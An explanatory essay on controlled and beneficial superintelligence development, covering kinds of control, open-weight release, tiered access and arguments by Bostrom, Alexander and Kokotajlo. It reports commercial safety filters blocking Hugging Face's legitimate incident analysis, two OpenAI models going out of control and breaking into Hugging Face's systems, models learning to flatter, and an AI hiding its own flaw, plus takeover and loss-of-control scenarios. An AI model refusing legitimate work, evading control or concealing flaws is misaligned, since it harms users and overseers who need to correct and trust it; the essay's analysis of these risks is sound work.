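# Controlled and beneficial development of superintelligence: what it could mean in practice

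## What is to be controlled, and what would count as beneficial

Superintelligence usually means an artificial intelligence (AI) system that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all domains. Nobody has built one yet, but several leading AI companies say they intend to. Company heads, scientists and campaigners who agree on little else about the project tend to say that superintelligence should be developed in a controlled and beneficial way, but they do not all mean the same thing. "Controlled" can refer to the machine, to the research that leads to it, or to who ends up holding it. "Beneficial" does not specify who should benefit or when.

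Published definitions of superintelligence differ slightly. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as AI that can accomplish any cognitive work far beyond human level, whereas artificial general intelligence can do most cognitive work about as well as people. The organisers of the Statement on Superintelligence, an October 2025 call for a ban, set the bar a little lower, at AI that significantly outperforms all humans on "essentially all" cognitive tasks (reprinted by the blogger thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*). The difference would matter to someone drafting a law, because a system that outclassed every scientist, general and programmer but wrote poor poetry would fall outside the stricter definition and be just as hard to control.

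A US executive order of September 2026 applies the name "Super Intelligence" to everything that US law calls artificial intelligence, including spam filters. Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that the technology industry typically reserves the one-word term "superintelligence" for an intellect beyond human abilities.

### How developers make AI systems

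An AI model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Developers train the model rather than writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Training repeatedly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each part of its network influences the others. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides training into two main stages. In pre-training, which takes the most computing power, the model learns patterns from very large amounts of data. In post-training, the developer refines the model, for instance by rewarding outputs it wants and penalising those it does not.

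For practical purposes, the finished weights are the model. Anyone with a copy and enough machines can run it or retrain it to behave differently. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download the weights. Compute is the computing power needed to train and run a model: the chips, the software that manages them and the data centres that house them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as better ones appear. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues put open-weight models 3 to 12 months behind the frontier in mid-2026, depending on the ability.

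Much of the difficulty of control comes from building AI systems by training them. A trained model is a vast table of numbers rather than a set of rules that an engineer wrote and can read, so its developer has to test it to find out what it does. Training can go wrong in at least two ways. The developer may reward a poor stand-in for what it wants. For example, a model rewarded for answers people like may learn to flatter them. Or the model may learn a goal that fits every training example but leads it to act wrongly in situations that training never covered.

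In recursive self-improvement, AI would do the research that produces more capable AI, which would then do more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes the end point as an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. The company wrote that this had not happened and was not inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. People worry that a flaw in one generation could pass into the next without anyone checking for it. Giella quotes Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of such a process if nothing constrains it.

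### Three things that "controlled" may describe

In its most familiar sense, control means control of the AI system itself. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2017 paper *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, used the term "control problem" for the question of how to design AI systems so that they do what their designers intend. Safety researchers now usually divide this problem into alignment and control. Alignment is a model's tendency to use its abilities in line with human intentions and values. Control, in this narrower sense, is people's ability to influence the system's behaviour, and to adjust or halt it when it acts in unwanted ways. Bostrom's term is broad enough to cover work on both, and the distinction matters most when a system has good aims but people cannot correct or stop it.

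"Controlled" may also describe the research, meaning that someone can steer development, slow it or stop it. A company's power to stop its own work is only part of this. Bostrom imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to design and test once the rest of the system works. A developer with a comfortable lead can take that time, but one with close rivals may lose its lead by doing so, possibly to a less careful developer. In a milder, real case, OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models that September to do safety and security work. It said that the pause significantly hurt its competitive position, and that it often makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories keep comparable standards. OpenAI had control over its own research during the pause, but nobody had that control over the whole field.

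Another part of control is possession, meaning whether it is settled who has the weights, who may use the model and who may alter it. A developer can restrict access by keeping the weights on its own guarded computers and letting customers send questions over the internet. It can also publish the weights, but then it cannot recall them. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues describe the risks of release as international and irreversible, since users can remove the safeguards fairly easily. Theft has much the same effect as publication, except that fewer people get a copy and the owner may not know who they are.

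Control in one of these senses does not guarantee control in the others. A government that halted all AI research tomorrow would control the research but not the open-weight models already on people's computers. A company might build a perfectly obedient system and lose the weights within a week to a foreign intelligence service, which the system would then obey. So when a company or a minister promises "controlled development", the promise is unclear unless they specify which of the three senses they mean.

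### What would count as beneficial

In addition to the control problem, Bostrom described a political problem, which is how to bring about a situation in which the people or institutions empowered by advanced AI use it to promote the common good. On this definition, benefit depends on how the holders use the system as well as on how the system behaves, so solving the control problem may leave the political problem unsolved.

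A government could tell its AI system to read every citizen's messages and list the likely dissidents. If the system did this accurately, did nothing else, and stopped when officials told it to, it would be under control in every sense above, but the result would be a police state. Anthropic lists mass surveillance by authoritarian governments among the harms that could follow even if people continue to direct AI research and judge its results. Bostrom worries that a small group could monopolise the benefits of advanced AI, and such a group would want a system that follows orders.

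The opposite failure, a beneficial system that people can't control, can happen even when everyone means well. Suppose a health ministry hands its hospitals, drug trials and supply chains to a system whose makers sincerely want to end disease and have trained it to share that aim. Patients do well, but after a few years no official can follow the system's reasons, and nobody can switch it off without closing the hospitals. If it began to go wrong, people might not notice, and could do little if they did. OpenAI says that even perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues, uses the term "passive loss of control" for cases like the ministry's, in which people rely so heavily on AI for important decisions that they gradually lose control.

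Whether the ministry's system is beneficial depends on what one counts as a benefit. Someone who counts lives saved would say it is, at least so far. OpenAI says AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. By that standard, control is part of the benefit, so an excellent health service that nobody can redirect would fall short.

The definition also leaves open whose good counts toward the common good, and Bostrom shows that the answer can change what one should do. Almost 1% of the world's population dies each year. If superintelligence would probably cut that rate sharply, someone who gives priority to people now alive would see even a modest delay as a serious loss. Someone who weighs all future generations equally would see little value in an earlier start itself, but great value in lowering the chance of a catastrophe that ends the human future. These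 two people could agree on every technical fact and still disagree about whether a ten-year pause would be beneficial.

### Why the question is practical in December 2026

When Bostrom wrote, this was a distant prospect. AI systems now do much of the work of building AI systems. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. People still supplied the goals, and Anthropic reported that Claude was far behind skilled staff in choosing them, though the gap is narrowing. The company took 129 moments when its researchers had taken a wrong direction, showed Claude models the work up to that point, and had another Claude judge whether the model or the human chose the better next step. The best model of November 2025 beat the human choice 51% of the time, and the best of April 2026 did so 64% of the time. The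 scores are inflated because the company picked moments where the human had erred, but the improvement is clear.

A company's figures about itself deserve some suspicion, but in November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an outside assessment of Anthropic's internal data. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had been rising since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. It also found that human researchers were still in charge of the process, which falls short of recursive self-improvement but is much closer to it than anything in 2017.

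AI developers have started to ask for restraint. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the AI world to slow improvements in its models' capabilities, according to Scripps News in *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, The Indian Express reported, while President Trump and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia disagreed with it. OpenAI has since proposed limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people.

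### One attempt at a test

"Controlled and beneficial" can guide people only if there is some way to tell whether a project meets that description. The Statement on Superintelligence is one of the few attempts to set criteria. Its signatories want a prohibition on developing superintelligence until two conditions hold: a broad consensus among scientists that developers can build it safely and keep it under control, and strong support from the public (Future of Life Institute, *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*).

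Both conditions are more useful than the bare slogan because they could turn out to be unmet, but they are still loose. The text doesn't specify what share of scientists would make a consensus broad, or who would declare that one exists. The public condition is easier to measure. The organisers' own polling, which thezvi cites, found 64% agreement with the statement's position and 5% support for the status quo. But public support is at best a rough guide to the common good, since a majority can welcome a system that harms a minority or people not yet born. Neither condition covers who would hold the resulting system, so scientists could agree that a project is safe, and voters could approve it, before anyone had decided this.

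There are five broad competing views on how to reach the goal. Advocates of openness want developers to release research and models to everyone or, more cautiously, to publish their goals, capabilities and safety methods but keep the code private. Advocates of restricted access want only a few careful actors to hold the strongest systems. Supporters of outside oversight want people not employed by the developer to inspect or supervise its work. Supporters of pacing want developers to slow, but not halt, the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. Campaigners for a ban want nobody to build superintelligence until there is good reason to think it safe.

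## The case for releasing research and models to everyone

Advocates of openness think the greatest danger is that a single company or government will own superintelligence, and they consider its development controlled only if nobody can get that monopoly. When Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI in 2015, Musk told the journalist Steven Levy that the best defence against misuse of AI was to give it to as many people as possible. Bostrom quotes the remark, including Musk's reasoning that if everyone has AI powers, no small group can have "AI superpower". Scott Alexander's Slate Star Codex post *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) reprints more of the interview, in which Altman said he expected OpenAI's work to surpass human intelligence and promised that everyone would be able to use whatever the group developed.

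OpenAI did not keep this up. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, noted that the company had not released an open language model since GPT-2 in 2019, though it was planning to. This matters because openness is more valuable when a developer is committed to it. Rivals who expect to share the benefits of AI even if they lose the race have less reason to put speed before safety. But as Bostrom pointed out, a developer that can stop sharing its models when they become valuable has made no credible promise to share.

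### The case in 2026

Much of the technology industry now supports this view. By August 2026 more than 270 companies and organisations, including Meta, Nvidia, Google, the French developer Mistral and OpenAI itself, had signed Microsoft's open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models, and much of the letter is about national leadership. It also makes a commercial version of Musk's argument, that any firm can build on a model whose weights it can download, and that the resulting competition keeps the gains from AI from being concentrated in a few hands. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, made a similar argument in an internal memo. According to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*, Tang holds that security comes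 from broad participation and oversight, not from technological barriers.

Many of these companies have money at stake. Özcan and colleagues observe that a developer may give a model away to raise demand for its other products, and a chip maker gains whenever more people run models on their own machines. These interests don't make the companies' arguments wrong, but each argument needs to be checked separately.

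Independent scrutiny is probably the best argument for release. The letter's signatories say that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, whereas a broad community can examine and repair an open one. Bostrom gives a reason to think that outside scrutiny helps safety more than capability. A team soon finds out if its model can't do a task, but it can wrongly believe for a long time that the model is safe. However, open weights give outsiders less to examine than the name suggests. In August 2026, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* found that none of sixteen notable open releases came with the account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without that account, outsiders can study what a model does but can't retrace how training produced that behavior.

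Open models are also cheap and easy to adapt. According to Mozilla, on 1 September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed model on a general index, at 60% of the price. The report's examples of adaptation include a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. In East Africa, farmers photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is small enough to run on the handset. But a leaf classifier is far less capable than a frontier model. Examples like these are good evidence for releasing modest models, but little evidence on whether to release a superintelligent one.

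Making weights freely available does not give everyone equal power, because running and improving a large model takes computing hardware. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, the most common obstacle to using open models was the cost of infrastructure, which 27% named. Bostrom argued in 2017 that if everybody has the same algorithms, the advantage passes to whoever has the most compute, which roughly means those who are already rich and powerful. Some people may prefer that to rule by whichever laboratory got lucky. He also described a case in which openness would concentrate power, the opposite of what Musk wanted. If compute is plentiful and everything is public except one missing idea, a handful of people who hit on that idea could overtake everyone.

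### What a download allows, and why nobody can undo it

A developer that keeps a model's weights private can refuse a customer's request, log it, suspend the account, and correct or withdraw the model. Someone who has downloaded the weights doesn't need the developer's cooperation. They can run the model offline, keep their data private, stay on an old version indefinitely, and fine-tune the model by training it further on their own data.

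In July 2026, an open model helped Hugging Face, a company that hosts such models, investigate a break-in by an autonomous AI agent. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), staff first tried to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events with leading commercial models, but safety filters blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Zhipu, on the company's own machines. They finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days, without sending the stolen credentials in the records outside the company. Clem Delangue, the company's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open models allowed the work "without asking anyone's permission".

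Attackers don't need permission to use an open model either, and the developer can't withdraw it later because people can copy the weights without limit. A developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model can correct it for every user at once, but deleting its own copy of an open model doesn't affect the copies others already have. Licences are a weak substitute for that control. Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that its models served Chinese military purposes. Microsoft and its fellow signatories, who support release, acknowledge that developers can't control released weights and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They still oppose prohibition because defenders need capable models too.

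### How far open models trail the best closed ones

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) estimates that the best open-weight model was about three months behind the best public closed one on 3 December 2026. It measures the lag by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a long-running index. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, had the highest score of any open model, 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Claude Fable 5.2 led overall with 368. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

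Other estimates of the gap are larger. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of four months for the first part of 2026, up from about three in October 2025. For cyber abilities, it gives six to seven months in October 2026. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) placed GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten for earlier open models. *How far behind are open models?*, an undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions but eight to ten on tests with private ones. A developer can tune a model to a public test, even unintentionally, so the private figure may be closer to the truth.

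A lag in months also doesn't show how large the difference in ability is. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on another index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. It predicts that the lag of Chinese models, many of them open, will grow to as much as nine months, citing tighter American rules on chips and stronger defences against distillation, the practice of training one model on another's outputs.

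Overall, these figures support the anti-monopoly camp. If any developer can get most of the way to the frontier within a year and then give the result away, no company has exclusive use of a published model's abilities for long. But the figures cover only models that the public can use. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and a company on the way to superintelligence would have strong reasons not to release its best system. If AI speeds up AI research, a three-month lag will also mean a much larger difference in ability than it does now.

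### Whether safeguards survive modification

Developers protect a closed model by training it to refuse harmful requests and by surrounding it with filters and monitoring. Releasing the model removes the filters and monitoring, because they run on the developer's computers. The refusal training stays in the weights, where anyone can alter it.

The findings on how long safety training lasts are discouraging. A study cited in Özcan and colleagues' mid-2025 review found that users accidentally weakened a model's safety training while adapting it for other purposes, and that standard tests often missed the change. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI's 2026 analysis found that safeguards on open models are easy to bypass because nobody controls access.

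Testing a model as released therefore reveals only part of the risk. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, assessed the released form of GLM-5.2 and found its safeguards mixed. They blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models used for comparison, and they allowed help with developing cyber attacks. Even a better score would not have shown what the model would do after someone else retrained it. For an open model, it is more useful to measure what it can do with no safeguards at all.

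Researchers are trying to build protections that last. Some train models to resist tampering, and others try to remove dangerous knowledge from the weights. Özcan and colleagues call these methods promising but early-stage, and report doubts about whether removed knowledge stays removed when someone tries to restore it. Dario Amodei, in a July 2026 statement for Anthropic, also sees promise in recent work on training models in separable modules. If one of these methods proved reliable, much of the case against release would weaken.

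### Would many AIs hold one another in check?

Levy asked Musk and Altman what would happen if a "Dr. Evil" used their technology. Altman replied that most people are good and together contain the bad ones, and that many AIs would likewise stop the occasional bad actor. He thought a single AI vastly more powerful than anything else would be worse, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or fell into the wrong hands. This argument applies to the control problem as well as to monopoly, since if people lost control of one system, others of similar ability that were still under human control could contain it.

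Bostrom finds this "quite problematic" for several reasons. Copies or close variants of one design may share a flaw and fail together. Openness makes this more likely, because laboratories that can borrow working code have less need to invent their own. Distillation, which the letter's signatories defend as a legitimate technique, may add to the problem if a model picks up its teacher's faults along with its abilities. Systems that work well individually can also interact badly. In the Flash Crash of 2010, simple automated trading programs helped cause a plunge in US share prices within minutes, and AIs that can plan and make deals with one another might fail in stranger ways.

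His deeper objection is that a balance among AIs need not favour humans. Early humans competed with one another constantly, but this did not save the other human-like species, which are now extinct. The AIs might likewise restrain each other for a time and still leave people with no say.

He does describe a world where the argument could work. Different developers give their AIs different goals, no AI or coalition is strong enough to seize power, and the AIs compete for human customers as companies do. But companies behave tolerably in part because states force them to, so this world needs a state strong enough to enforce the law on AIs. Without one, he suggests, a closer comparison might be seventeenth-century Europe, with the AIs as great powers and humans as small principalities looking for a protector.

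The Hugging Face break-in is a small real-life test of the case for open release. The company did not at first know whose AI had attacked it. Sherman (2026) reported in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that OpenAI then announced the intruders were two of its own models, which had gone out of control. The damage therefore came from closed American models, while an open Chinese model, months behind the frontier, helped Hugging Face recover. The incident illustrates Altman's argument well, although the AI that went out of control was his own company's.

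The Hugging Face episode supports only part of this argument. The intruders had already spent a weekend moving through the company's systems when GLM-5.2 worked out what had happened, and the model did not keep them out. It was also a tool following its users' instructions, so the episode provides no evidence on whether AIs with aims of their own would balance one another. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

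The case for open release depends heavily on whether attackers or defenders gain more when everyone has the same AI. Delangue argues that a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, who calls this overstated because a hospital can't adapt as fast as a ransomware gang, which can change its tactics in a week. A test that Epoch AI published in October 2026 supports Papadatos, at least in one setting. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for six releases before the fixes had reached users, at about $1,000 each.

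Biology may be worse. Amodei fears that a capable model could soon help someone turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if all went well. Where attackers have such an advantage, giving more people access to more AIs increases the number who might start a disaster without giving the rest a way to stop it. Altman's reply to the Dr. Evil question assumes that the good majority can act in time.

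### Alexander's objection: the least careful person sets the pace

Alexander replied to Musk and Altman on Slate Star Codex soon after OpenAI's launch. He imagines an alternative 1920s in which well-meaning people fear that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. They discover a bomb that anyone can build from car parts, but a mistake in building it blows up half the planet. They post the instructions to every household, which prevents a monopoly, but everyone is dead within a week.

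Alexander uses the story to argue that if research is public, the most careless person in the world decides when to go ahead, however cautious everyone else is. A careful researcher, "Dr. Good", works out how to build superintelligence but holds off for years of testing. If Dr. Good has published the work so far, "Dr. Amoral" can download it and start the machine that day. Alexander also thinks the Dr. Evil question misses the main danger. A villain could control a superintelligence only if someone had solved the control problem, which is more than Alexander expects.

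He then asks whether monopoly is bad enough to justify the risk. He points out that Microsoft once seemed unassailable but rivals overtook it, and that governments break up companies that grow too strong. He does not think rich people having better AI than poor people is a problem on the scale of human extinction. This part of the essay is less convincing. His argument depends on governments noticing a rising power in time and remaining willing to oppose it, and he says little about the case that worries Amodei most, in which a government is itself the monopolist.

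Supporters of open release can reply that this objection assumes a sudden jump in capability, and Alexander mostly concedes the point. He writes that if AI improves slowly and stays easy to control, there will be many systems of similar strength, people can adjust them as they go, and OpenAI's plan makes the most sense. His objection depends on a "hard takeoff", in which AI goes from weak to overwhelmingly powerful within weeks, too fast for anyone to take countermeasures. He thought this likely enough to plan for, partly because the evolution from early humans with spears to modern ones with nuclear weapons took so little time by evolutionary standards.

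So far, progress has fitted the slow picture better. Capabilities have risen quickly but over years, several companies are near the front, and downloading a frontier-class model doesn't give people the compute to build its successor. Dr. Amoral can strip the safeguards from today's models but can't start an intelligence explosion at home. This is less reassuring than it was, because Alexander was asking about the final stage before superintelligence, and AI now does a growing share of AI research. Even if progress stays gradual, his objection applies to any model, superintelligent or not, that could help one reckless person start an epidemic, because that person would decide whether to do it.

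### Releasing in tiers

If the danger depends on what a particular model can do, release rules can differ between models. Özcan and colleagues propose that a model's openness should depend on how well its developer can show that release is safe. Most models would remain free to download. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer could give the weights only to researchers whose credentials it had checked, much as medical databases such as UK Biobank share sensitive records. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they use the model without receiving the weights. Both arrangements keep some of the benefit of outside scrutiny, but they cost money to run, and if even one trusted researcher leaked the weights, the model would in effect be fully released.

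A developer that keeps its model's weights private may achieve little if another publishes a model of similar ability. In 2025 Anthropic warned that its Claude Opus 4 might help people make weapons of mass destruction, and it kept the weights private. Özcan and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's open-weight R1 was by then outscoring Opus 4 on general benchmarks, although these do not measure weapons risk. Amodei wants governments to require safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and accepts that such a rule would have to be global and include China. In the United States, the White House's voluntary reviews reportedly did not yet cover open models when The Next Web wrote about them.

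Özcan and colleagues ask for evidence that starts with tests for specific threats. An evaluator would measure, for example, how much the model helps someone with moderate training produce a pathogen, which a general benchmark cannot show. Government safety institutes would set the thresholds with specialists in fields such as biology and chemical weapons. Özcan and colleagues suggest presenting the evidence as a safety case, a structured argument in which the developer makes precise claims about the system's safety and supports each with evidence. Since they also stress how easily users can undo safeguards, a convincing case for open release would have to cover the ways others might modify the model.

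That is hard to prove, and it gets harder as models become more capable. Özcan and colleagues accept that some models may never qualify for any open tier, which would leave most of the world without access to them. A superintelligent system would be the least likely to qualify, so the rule would probably prevent the release of the technology that Musk wanted everyone to have.

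## The case for opening goals, capabilities and safety methods but not code

Supporters of partial openness want developers to publish information such as what an AI system is for, how it scores on tests, how staff check that it is safe and who in the company can stop the project, but to keep the code and weights private. They share the fear that a small group could end up in sole control of superintelligence, but they don't think the answer is to give everyone the means to build it.

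Bostrom supplied much of the reasoning in 2017. He described openness as a vector, since a laboratory can be more open in some respects than in others, and he judged each kind of openness separately. He noted that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for example by installing always-on webcams and microphones so that outsiders could follow research conversations and management meetings.

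### Bostrom's verdict on each kind of openness

| What the developer opens | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term, dangerous close to superintelligence | Rivals draw level, so the leader can't pause for safety work or accept a slower but safer system |
| Safety methods | Good, unless they reveal too much about the rest of the system | Outside researchers can add their labour and independent views |
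| Capabilities and expectations | Mixed | Society can prepare and supervise, but the race may intensify |
| Goals and governance | Generally good | Projects with widely shared aims gain support, and rivals have more reason to trust one another |

Bostrom called his conclusions tentative. He thought sharing data was much like sharing code, with the added problem of users' privacy. He favored open safety methods and open goals whether one gives priority to people now alive or weighs all future generations equally, so supporters of partial openness don't have to settle that dispute first.

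His view on releasing code depends on how far off superintelligence is. If it was still distant, he reasoned, anything a laboratory released would have spread anyway by the time it mattered, so early openness brought benefits with little downside. It was easy to assume in 2017 that superintelligence was distant. Now that AI does much of the work of building AI, a developer can't be confident that today's code will be widely known anyway by the final stage of development, so the case against publishing it is stronger.

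The case for openness about capabilities is the least settled of the four. If developers publish what their systems can do, a government can see when and where to step in, which makes nationalisation more likely. Publishing code makes it less likely, because it leaves less for a state to seize. Whether nationalisation would be good depends on who would otherwise hold the system. People also disagree about who should be told. Bostrom imagines technocrats who would tell only selected experts, for fear of a public quarrel like the European one over genetically modified crops. He also imagines democrats who reply that programmers and company heads should not decide such things alone.

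A year earlier, Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, had distinguished more finely between kinds of technical material. She was more willing for developers to share papers and data than code, because it is hard to rebuild a working program from a paper. This is probably less true now that AI models can write so much of the code. She also suggested publishing the objective function, the part of the code that specifies what the system should pursue, while withholding the code that pursues it. The public could then check whether the objective reflected society's values. With today's models, this check would reveal less than she hoped, because a model can learn a goal that differs from the one its developer rewarded. It would still be useful for showing people what the company wanted.

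### Why outsiders may help safety more than capability

Opening up a laboratory's AI systems to outside experts doesn't obviously make AI safer. Secrecy prevents those experts from making the systems safer, but also from making them more capable. Openness might speed both kinds of work without changing the balance between them. As Bostrom saw, the argument for openness needs some reason to think that safety gains more.

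Bostrom's main reason, which also supports releasing weights, is that developers get better feedback about capability than about safety. Dangerous behaviour might appear only in a situation nobody has tried. Wishful thinking can therefore more easily distort judgements of safety, and people with no stake in the project are more likely to catch it. He compares this with the dispute between the flu researchers closest to the work and epidemiologists in the neighbouring field over whether it is wise to make flu viruses more dangerous in order to study them.

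Outsiders may also be more inclined than insiders to choose safety work, because everyone benefits from safety, while the developer collects much of the profit from capability. This part of the argument is weaker. Bostrom concedes that outsiders might prefer capability work because it is more fun or shows off their skill. He also allows that an exceptionally conscientious team could lose focus by admitting less conscientious helpers. But he warns that most teams will think they are exceptional whether or not they are, which makes that concern a convenient excuse for staying closed.

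The argument from feedback is persuasive, but publishing documents brings only some of that feedback. Experts can criticise the reasoning behind a safety method from a written description, but they have to test a particular model to learn whether the method works on it. A developer that wants both kinds of feedback therefore has to give researchers some access to its models, even if it never gives them the weights.

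### The commitment dilemma

Bostrom's view of code suggests that a developer could publish freely while superintelligence is distant and stop when it gets close. The developer would get the early benefits, such as faster science and easier recruitment of researchers who like to publish, without helping its rivals in the final stage of the race.

Other people can anticipate the plan to close later, so early openness does not assure them that nobody will monopolise the results. If the developer somehow made its promise to stay open irreversible, rivals could be reassured, but it would then have to publish its code when doing so is most dangerous. Bostrom doesn't claim to resolve this problem. He notes that if opening up later is easier than closing again, a developer that starts out open gives up a valuable option.

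OpenAI's history shows that a company's early policy may have little effect on its later decisions. In 2025, Altman announced that OpenAI would release its first open language model since GPT-2. The publication Inc. Russia attributed the decision to growing pressure from competitors such as DeepSeek, rather than to the company's founding promise.

Partial openness can avoid some of the dilemma, because a company can commit to sharing the gains from AI without sharing the code. Bostrom suggests that developers hold stock in one another, set up joint research ventures or pledge to collaborate, perhaps with a neutral third party to monitor progress and settle disputes. A company that owns a tenth of its rival loses less if the rival wins, so it has less reason to cut corners on safety. Pledges are weaker. In 2018 OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned,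 safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, but the promise left OpenAI room to decide whether a rival fit that description.

Openness can still help companies that do not fully trust each other. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat the choice between careful and careless development as a game between two companies. Let p be the probability that a company assigns to its rival being careful. Being careful is the better choice when

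p × a + (1 − p) × b > p × c + (1 − p) × d

Suppose the company gains a = 4 if both are careful, b = 0 if only it is careful, c = 3 if only it is careless, and d = 2 if both are careless. It should then be careful only if p, the probability that its rival is careful, is above two thirds. If the rival's disclosures raise p from 0.5 to 0.8, the company's best choice changes from careless to careful.

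Under the same formula, if being the only careless company were worth 5 instead of 3, a company would do better by being careless at any value of p. Openness about intentions would no longer help. The payoffs would have to change, for example through a fine or a share in the rival's profits. Askell and colleagues accept that full openness is rarely warranted, and they recommend that rivals increase openness step by step, so that neither has much to lose if the other fails to reciprocate.

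### Kokotajlo's case against secret development

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, once thought openness about AGI would be bad for humanity because it would intensify the race to build it. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he explains why he changed his mind. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human at every cognitive task, which is close to what others call superintelligence.

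He expects a company that builds such a system to hide it for months while using it to build better ones. Its leaders would fear public backlash, competitors and government intervention. They would probably tell the White House, because a president who already knew would treat a whistleblower as a traitor instead of shutting the project down. A few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the AI was trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to take seriously.

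Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely build a superhuman system that has the wrong goals and believe it to be safe. A flaw in an AI could lead it to hide that flaw, and a small, hurried group would have trouble noticing. If the group succeeded in controlling the AI, it would have a perfectly obedient superhuman system and almost nobody watching. Its members might use the system to seize power, or start with something smaller, such as asking it how to avoid prosecution for risks they took earlier.

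He revised three of his earlier beliefs:

- **The race.** He used to think that announcing milestones would make rivals speed up. He now thinks they will go about as fast as they can regardless, and that the Chinese government will find out what is happening even if the American public does not. The Manhattan Project, he points out, kept the atomic bomb secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union.
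- **The choice between open and closed.** He had thought too simply about openness. Publishing the weights and code is one extreme and a project hidden from nearly everyone is the other, with a good deal of room between them.
- **Who gets there first.** He used to think the best protection against a seizure of power was for good people to win. He now expects conditions so chaotic that even good people would be tempted to abuse their position.

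Under his compromise, the public would learn what the latest systems can do, and could watch and criticise the people making the major decisions. Scientists would study the newest models and challenge the developer's safety case. The weights would stay secret so that terrorists could not get them.

Kokotajlo proposes commitments that a company could make now. Once its models reached specified scores, it would post its best internal results on a public leaderboard. It would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it was still using internally. It would publish its safety case and keep it current, invite public comment, and let employees criticise it online without asking permission. He estimates that this would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the safety problem.

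The access programme looks like the riskiest part. Some of the ten thousand people would very likely work for a foreign government or a competitor, and monitoring might not stop them from collecting outputs to train their own model. Kokotajlo admits that bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks company leaders and officials will exaggerate this drawback. He is probably right about safety cases and test scores, from which a rival would learn little about how to build anything, but the risk of giving people access to the models themselves is harder to dismiss.

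A reader commenting on Kokotajlo's essay objects that if a developer goes public with its work, the government may take over the project. The reader adds that even a well-meant public vote could produce a bad result, because no existing institution can reliably combine the wishes of all humanity. Kokotajlo concedes that under his plan the same small group would still decide. More people could object before it did, which is much more useful if the group can be shamed, persuaded or regulated.

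### Managed openness

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence* (2025), Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster, researchers at Meta, reject the goal of AI that improves itself without people. They want developers to build AI that does research together with humans, so that both become more capable, and they call the outcome "co-superintelligence". They argue that this joint work needs ordinary scientific openness, because researchers have to be able to reproduce one another's results and build on them. They regret that several industrial laboratories have moved away from such openness.

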